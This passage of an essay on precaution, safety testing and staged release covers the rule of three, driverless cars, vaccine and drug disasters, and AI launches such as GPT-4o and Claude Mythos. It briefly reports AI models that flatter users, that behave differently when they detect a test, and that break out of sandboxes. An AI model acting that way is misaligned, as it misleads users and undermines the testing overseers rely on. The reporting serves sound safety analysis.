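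The same delay can do far more harm at one time than at another. In a pandemic, a month's delay leaves millions of people exposed to a known danger. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent study, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and helped the wider economy.

Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) describes three technologies that societies held back despite their apparent value. He wrote it for the research group AI Impacts and drew on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

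- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place after regulators had already approved several vaccines.
- Restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by means such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year.

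Korzekwa warns that he writes more confidently than he feels, and his estimates are very rough. The figure for geoengineering assumes that it would work safely, which its opponents doubt. He is more convincing on how restrictions affect knowledge. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as utilities built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction and small-scale experiments with new designs, so engineers learned less about building plants cheaply and safely. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but small experiments are one of the main ways to find out, and blocking them makes it harder to gather that evidence.

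### How common false alarms are

The second *Late lessons* volume includes a review of alleged false alarms. Its authors, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases in which somebody had alleged needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 passed:

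| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it did not have this effect in humans. The other false alarms concerned food irradiation, the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu.

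The swine flu case caused the most human harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The rate among vaccinated people was at least five times that among everyone else. By the time officials suspended the programme, 40 million people had received the vaccine.

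Ford said he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution", but his way of guarding against the virus was to roll out a new vaccine quickly. One government adviser had proposed producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control feared that distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. With hindsight, storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm, but if the flu had returned, many people might have died because of the delay.

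Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They show that many famous examples of overreaction are poor ones, but their method makes false alarms hard to find. It takes a lot of research to become confident that something is harmless, and some of the 32 unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Their definition also leaves out the MMR scare, because no government restricted the vaccine, although many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. No such list could include the drugs that companies never developed because approval had become too expensive. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Tickner was also a participant at Wingspread, so he was not a neutral judge of precaution.

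Nuclear power shows how much an estimate of the losses from caution can depend on separating them from losses with other causes. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. They blame inflation, expensive borrowing and slower growth in demand for electricity. Korzekwa puts more weight on regulation, which he thinks was raising costs from about 1970. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case only some of the loss Korzekwa describes was due to caution.

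### Calculating whether to wait

A decision maker can more usefully estimate the harm from releasing a particular product too early and from waiting too long, because history gives no general rate of false alarms to apply to new products. Suppose a company has an AI product ready for release, and each month of use is worth 10 units to society. There is a 5 percent chance that the product has a fault that would cause 2,000 units of harm. A three-month test would catch such a fault 60 percent of the time, and the company could then repair it before release.

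**waiting saves** 0.05 × 2,000 × 0.60 = **60 units**

**waiting costs** 3 × 10 = **30 units**

The company should run the test. It should release at once only if the chance of a fault is below the level at which the saving and the cost are equal:

**break-even chance** = 30 ÷ (2,000 × 0.60) = **2.5 percent**

If the company could undo most of the damage, the same fault would cost only 200 units. The test would then save 6 units but still cost 30, so the company should release now. The break-even chance would rise to 25 percent.

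| Situation | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of harm costing 2,000 | 60 | 30 | Wait |
| Chance is 2.5% | 30 | 30 | Either |
| Company can undo the harm, which costs only 200 | 6 | 30 | Release |
| Test catches only 20% of faults | 20 | 30 | Release |
| Company waits three months without testing | 0 | 30 | Release |
| Product has passed one test, and the company considers another | 25 | 30 | Release |

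A pause has no value in this model unless somebody uses it to learn or repair something. Further testing also becomes less valuable once the product passes the first test, because the chance of a fault drops from 5 percent to about 2.1 percent, below the break-even level. That level assumes that a second test would catch 60 percent of the faults the first one missed. It would probably catch fewer, because faults that escape one test often escape similar ones.

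The answer also depends on whose losses the decision maker counts. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses from the company, the company would count the harm as 200 and release immediately, even though society still stood to lose 2,000. A regulator may make the opposite mistake. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed when they approve something harmful but get little credit when a product they approve does well. A regulator who ignored the 30 units would ask for the second test, and probably a third.

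Nobody is likely to know that the chance of a fault is exactly 5 percent, but the company only has to judge whether it is above 2.5 percent. Suppose one engineer estimates 1 percent and another 10 percent. Running the test wastes 18 units if the lower estimate is right, while skipping it loses 90 if the higher one is right. The company should therefore run the test unless it is more than 83 percent sure of the lower estimate.

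Some people would wait at even lower odds. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason. A company that could not survive a loss of 2,000 units, or a government facing an irreversible harm, might reasonably run the test even if the chance of a fault were only 1 or 2 percent.

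## Deciding how much testing is enough

A three-month test is worth running only if it would probably catch the fault. That depends on how many times the testers try the product and how closely their trials resemble real use. Developers often cite a clean record, meaning a series of trials without a serious failure, as evidence that a product is safe. A clean record does limit how high the failure rate can be, but that limit is usually much higher than the record seems to suggest.

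### The rule of three

Suppose that a product fails in a share *p* of all trials, and that the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean record became a real surprise, and by convention they draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

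Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on a product's failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n. A product with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of sets of n trials. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on what people knew about the product before they tested it, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

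If an AI company runs 10,000 test sessions without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. With 10 million sessions a day in real use, that record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 serious failures a day.

| Test sessions without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
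| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To decide how much testing is enough, a company can choose the highest failure rate it would accept and divide three by that rate. The invoice assistant described earlier sent a payment to the wrong account for one user in 100,000 each month. To rule out a rate that high, its maker would need 300,000 user-months of testing without a wrong payment. It would need about 92,000 user-months just to have a 60 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

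If the product fails during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A company that repairs the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier trials were of a different product. It must also report every series of tests it ran. A product whose true failure rate is 3/n has only a 5 percent chance of completing a series of n trials without a failure, but if the company runs ten series, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will have no failures.

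### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

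That is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20 percent if it equaled the human rate. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

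Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show by test driving alone, before release, that its cars would cause fewer deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were on the road. This is roughly what happened. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost 275 million miles, mostly as a taxi service.

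Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its count, they had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced these results in September 2026.

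This is a fair description for injuries, but there is still too little data on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report them separately. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Two, in San Francisco and Arizona, happened before the end of June 2026. If there were no others by then, the observed rate is 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, but the upper bound is 2.3, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison is rough because their figure covers all US roads, while Waymo's covers mainly city streets.

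Independent researchers have also found that driverless cars crash less often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless and human-driven vehicles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. A fair comparison is difficult because driverless operators must report even tiny scrapes, while many human drivers don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 22 percent of the 736 they examined. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile, over about 50 million miles. Its rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

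Nobody can repeat this calculation for most of Waymo's competitors. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that without mileage, researchers can compare crash types but not crash rates. Crash counts alone are easy to misread. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road.

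Kalra and Paddock's calculation also requires that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini describes this condition in a comment quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of its software. The total excludes motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and includes hardly any driving in snow. The old miles become weaker evidence of safety when Waymo changes its software or moves to a snowy city.

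Waymo therefore checks each new version against safety criteria before release and treats the mileage as a later test of those checks. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the Waymo system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests produce far more information per mile than ordinary driving, in which almost nothing goes wrong. However, they cover only dangers that someone has already met or imagined, and their results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

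### The Cutter accident

A large trial gives little protection if the company then sells a different product from the one tested. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In 1954 about 440,000 American children received it in a national trial. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory each tested the batches for live virus. On 12 April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine was safe and effective, and the US government licensed it the same day.

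Five companies then produced vaccine for the public, and the government relied mainly on their own safety tests. One of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, had not killed all the virus, probably because clumps of cell debris in the vaccine shielded some of it from the formaldehyde. About 120,000 doses came from batches that contained live virus, and these doses gave some 40,000 children a mild form of polio. The virus also spread to their families and neighbours. In all, it paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the announcement.

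At least 50 of the paralysed were children who had received the vaccine themselves, about one for every 2,400 doses. If the vaccine in the 1954 trial had been that dangerous, it would have paralysed about 180 of the 440,000 children, and the investigators would almost certainly have noticed. The trial was large enough to detect such a danger, but the fault arose later, in one company's factory.

Only tests of the factory's own output could have found the fault, and these covered too few doses. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a laboratory that tests 60 doses has a 94 percent chance of finding none.

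Boeing made a similar substitution with the 737 MAX airliner. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the company told regulators that one of the plane's new subsystems had already performed well in the KC-46 military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

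### Thalidomide

Testers may also never look for the harm that matters. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

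Kelsey considered the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more, and the review period restarted each time Merrell applied again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She suspected that a drug with this effect might also harm a foetus, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German maker withdrew it within days. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

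The FDA never approved thalidomide, but the drug still reached American patients. Companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use, and Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors. The doctors gave the tablets to about 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women, and many kept no proper records. At least 17 children in the United States were born with injuries from thalidomide, though some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

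The samples exposed people to almost all the risks of a trial but produced very little of the knowledge. In theory, 20,000 patients without a reported injury would put the upper bound on the risk of injury at 1 in 6,667. But thalidomide deforms limbs only if a woman takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy. If 100 of the patients took it in those weeks, the bound for their babies would be 3 in 100, and only if someone had examined all 100 babies and asked what their mothers had taken.

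### Why AI models are difficult to test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, that they are independent, and that the failure rate stays the same. Tests of a general-purpose AI model usually violate all three.

Testers' questions rarely match what users will ask, and even a perfectly representative sample can contain too few of the most dangerous cases. Suppose a system handles 10 million sessions a day and one in 1,000, or 10,000 a day, involves someone in a mental health crisis. A representative test of 10,000 sessions would include about ten such sessions. If all ten went well, the upper bound on the failure rate for this group would still be 26 percent, which allows up to 2,600 bad responses a day. (This uses the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) If the company deliberately ran 3,000 sessions of this kind and none failed,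 the bound would fall to 1 in 1,000.

Test questions also tend to resemble one another. If a set of 10,000 consists of 100 questions, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent. Failures in real use can come in clusters. When one user finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can try it the same day.

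A model's failure rate can change even if the model does not, because people find new uses for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. A test from the previous year would have contained few such conversations.

Another difficulty is that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but in an AI model a similar difference in behaviour may arise from training without anyone intending it. Repeating the same test does not help, since it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested. Testers can make their sessions harder to distinguish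 from real ones, or examine records of real use.

Kroll and colleagues add that a model is one component of a larger system, which includes the people and procedures around it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so good benchmark results are necessary but do not establish safety. One of their examples is a US healthcare model that was meant to identify the sickest patients but used the cost of their past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

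### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with its measurements in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency to please known as sycophancy. The main source for what happened inside the company is OpenAI's own account, which is unusually frank but omits how many people tested the model.

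The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

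Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also had a small number of users compare the model with the old one, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

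The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have prevented this. The people who tried the update were users asking their own questions, so the sample was better than in most tests. But OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The ratings also came too soon. Someone may enjoy hearing that quitting their job is a brilliant idea, then regret quitting a month later. In its first statement, which a user quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused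 too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good. The promise matters more, because the next fault will probably be something else nobody has thought to measure. But testers' impressions are sometimes wrong, and a company that acted on all of them would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release for a few days when testers have an unexplained doubt, and design a test for it.

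### Questions to ask about a tested product

When a seller says that a product has been tested, a buyer or regulator can ask:

- Which version did you test, and what have you changed since? For a physical product, ask for tests of samples from the production line. For an AI system, changes include new instructions and new connections to other software, even if the model is the same.
- How many trials did you run, and how many failed? Convert the upper bound into failures per day at the number of users you expect.
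- How many of the trials resembled my use? A hospital should count only the trials with medical questions, and a school only those with children.
- What did you count as a failure, and how long did you wait for it? If the people checking the results miss half of the failures, the upper bound doubles.
- Did you run other tests that you have not reported?
- Did you train or adjust the product on the same questions or ratings that you used to test it?
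- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and may someone else repeat them?
- Did anyone who tried the product have doubts about it? Ask what they were, who decided to go ahead, and why.

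## Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only when people use a product for their own purposes. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small or selected group and widens access only once the release meets set conditions. A fault then reaches fewer people before somebody finds it. Planning the release means choosing the first group, the size of each later step and the condition for taking it.

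### Drug trials and software

Drug companies have tested and released new drugs in stages for decades. In phase 1, doctors typically give a drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 typically involves up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 up to about 3,000. If regulators then approve the drug, doctors can prescribe it widely, and the company keeps collecting reports of side effects in phase 4.

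Software companies do much the same in days. Engineers install a new version on perhaps 1 percent of machines, compare the crash rate there with the rate on the rest, and install it more widely if they find no difference. They call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Engineers can usually restore the old version if something goes wrong, whereas doctors can't withdraw a dose that a patient has already taken.

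The security company CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages. But it sent smaller updates, which help the program recognise new threats, to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates contained an error. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If the company had started with 1 percent of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed.

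Spacing matters within a stage too. In March 2006 doctors at a London hospital gave six healthy men a new antibody drug, TGN1412, at intervals of about ten minutes. By the time the doctors realised how ill the first man was, all six had received the drug. All of them suffered organ failure but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one man.

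### The arithmetic of a first stage

Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000 each month, and the developer first releases it to 50,000 people. The developer should expect five cases in the first month, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. If the developer had released the product to 10 million people immediately, it should have expected 1,000 cases.

A first stage of the same size is much less useful for rarer harms:

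| Users harmed each month | Expected cases among 50,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected cases among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 5% | 10 |

By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million people in the first stage to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm that affects one user in a million.

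These figures assume that the developer hears about every case. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, the chance of hearing about a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users drops from 99 to 39 percent. Harms that also occur without the product are harder to detect. If 50 of the 50,000 users would have had the same illness in an ordinary month, the developer should now expect 55 cases, but chance alone would produce 55 or more in about one month in four. A comparison group without the product helps if both groups are large enough.

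The makers of vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, learned this from RotaShield. It went on sale in the United States in 1998 and caused a dangerous folding of the bowel in roughly one infant in 10,000. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had this condition, but so did one in a smaller placebo group, and the difference could easily have been chance. US officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine in July 1999 after 15 reports of the condition. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

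Short stages do not reveal slow harms. Suppose the harm still strikes one user in 10,000 for each month of use, but appears two years later. The developer gives the product to 50,000 people in the first month, 500,000 in the second and 10 million from the third. By the time the first victim falls ill, the product has caused about 22,000 cases that nobody can see yet. The first group provides a warning only if it starts more than two years before the later groups, and here it starts only two months before the largest one. The developer can look for early signs of the harm, such as changes in a blood test, or keep access narrow for longer. It should also keep following the first group after widening the release. The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after some gene therapies.

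### Choosing the group, the steps and the condition

A good first group resembles the later users, can recognise and report harm, and would not suffer badly from a failure. People who meet all three requirements are hard to find. A company's employees report faults readily, but they know the product too well to make a beginner's mistakes. Enthusiasts who volunteer may forgive faults that other people would not.

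A trusted group also provides little evidence about misuse, because few of its members intend any. The developer has to study misuse in another way, such as by paying experts to attack its safeguards.

The rule of three helps with the size of each step. After a month with *n* users and no harm, the upper bound on the monthly rate is 3/n. If the next stage has *k* times as many users, that bound allows up to

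**k × n × 3/n = 3k cases**

in its first month. After a clean month with 50,000 users, the bound therefore allows nine cases if the developer triples the number of users, 30 if it multiplies the number by ten, and 600 if it goes directly to 10 million. Tripling takes five steps to reach 10 million, while tenfold steps take three, so at a month per stage the more cautious plan costs two extra months.

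The maker of the invoice assistant could start with 30,000 users and a limit of $2,000 per payment. After a month without a wrong payment, the upper bound on the monthly rate is one wrong payment per 10,000 users, and the company expands to 300,000 users with the same limit. The upper bound for this stage is therefore 30 wrong payments a month, or $60,000 in losses. If none occur, the company admits all one million users and raises the limit to $20,000. The upper bound is then ten wrong payments a month, or $200,000 in losses. The faulty version described earlier would have a 95 percent chance of failing at the second stage.

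The company should write down the condition for moving on before the stage begins, when nobody is impatient yet. It should count the people who used the product, not everyone who had access. If the product fails, the repaired version has to repeat the stage.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists working with recombinant DNA in the 1970s staged their research by its estimated danger instead of by the number of people exposed. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a much easier method of combining DNA that many laboratories would soon be able to use.

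In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other introduced DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and the signatories acknowledged that their concern was based on judgements about potential risks. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists seem to have respected it.

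About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated hazard. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, riskier ones required protective cabinets and restricted access, and the riskiest required airlocks and sealed laboratories. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment.

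The first estimates of hazard were largely guesses, but the permitted work produced evidence to replace them. Researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not readily colonise the human gut. In an experiment designed as a severe test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The Institutes relaxed the rules in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, after which most experiments needed only basic precautions.

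Critics of Asilomar usually object to who attended and what the meeting covered. The scientists who organised it focused the agenda on accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Accidents were easier to agree on, but leaving out weapons was serious because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

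Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of local non-specialists questioned scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some additional safeguards, and the council agreed.

### Cruise and Waymo

A stage can also limit where and when a product operates. In June 2022 California allowed Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout the city, although the fire chief had complained that driverless cars were obstructing her crews. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine,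 and the state asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise kept expanding elsewhere, and by that autumn it was operating in Phoenix, Austin and Houston and preparing to start in several other cities.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging in the video. The lawyers did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive the regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards government. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and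 two days later the company stopped driverless service everywhere. It later admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo expanded more slowly. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, but kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024 and in Los Angeles until that November. When starting in a new area or on motorways, it has often carried its own employees before other passengers. In December 2023 two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move while being towed at an angle. Waymo reported the crashes to regulators, corrected the software and recalled 444 cars.

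A slower expansion might not have prevented Cruise's accident, which a human driver started. But regulators depend on a company's reports to decide whether to let it expand, and after the meeting California could no longer rely on Cruise's. It was easier for Waymo to be open about its two crashes, because nobody was hurt. Waymo has also resisted disclosure at times, suing California's motor vehicle department in 2022 to keep parts of its safety plans confidential.

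### GPT-2

OpenAI drew public attention to staged release in AI with GPT-2, a model that continued any text it received. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November.

Outside researchers used the nine months to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. People found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, two Brown University graduates made their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

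Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and with hindsight they were probably right about this model. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage of the release, because anyone could download each version. The early stages involved smaller models, so they provided only indirect evidence about the full one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, for a different reason. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

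Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* sets out the terms. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive security work, as did over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. By June, Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

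Anthropic then introduced two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but took both offline within days to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default. By 1 July the White House had cleared both Anthropic models (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

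Anthropic now releases one underlying model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is broadly available, with filters that redirect high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research to a weaker model. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply for it through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, introduced in October. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining that programme. Most people therefore gained access about two months after the first stage began, once Anthropic had filters it trusted, and not because the first group had used the model without incident.

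Some of the early users reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. The number of repairs matters most, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is repaired. Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck and advises managers to assign more staff to it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence of progress. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

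### GPT-6 Astra

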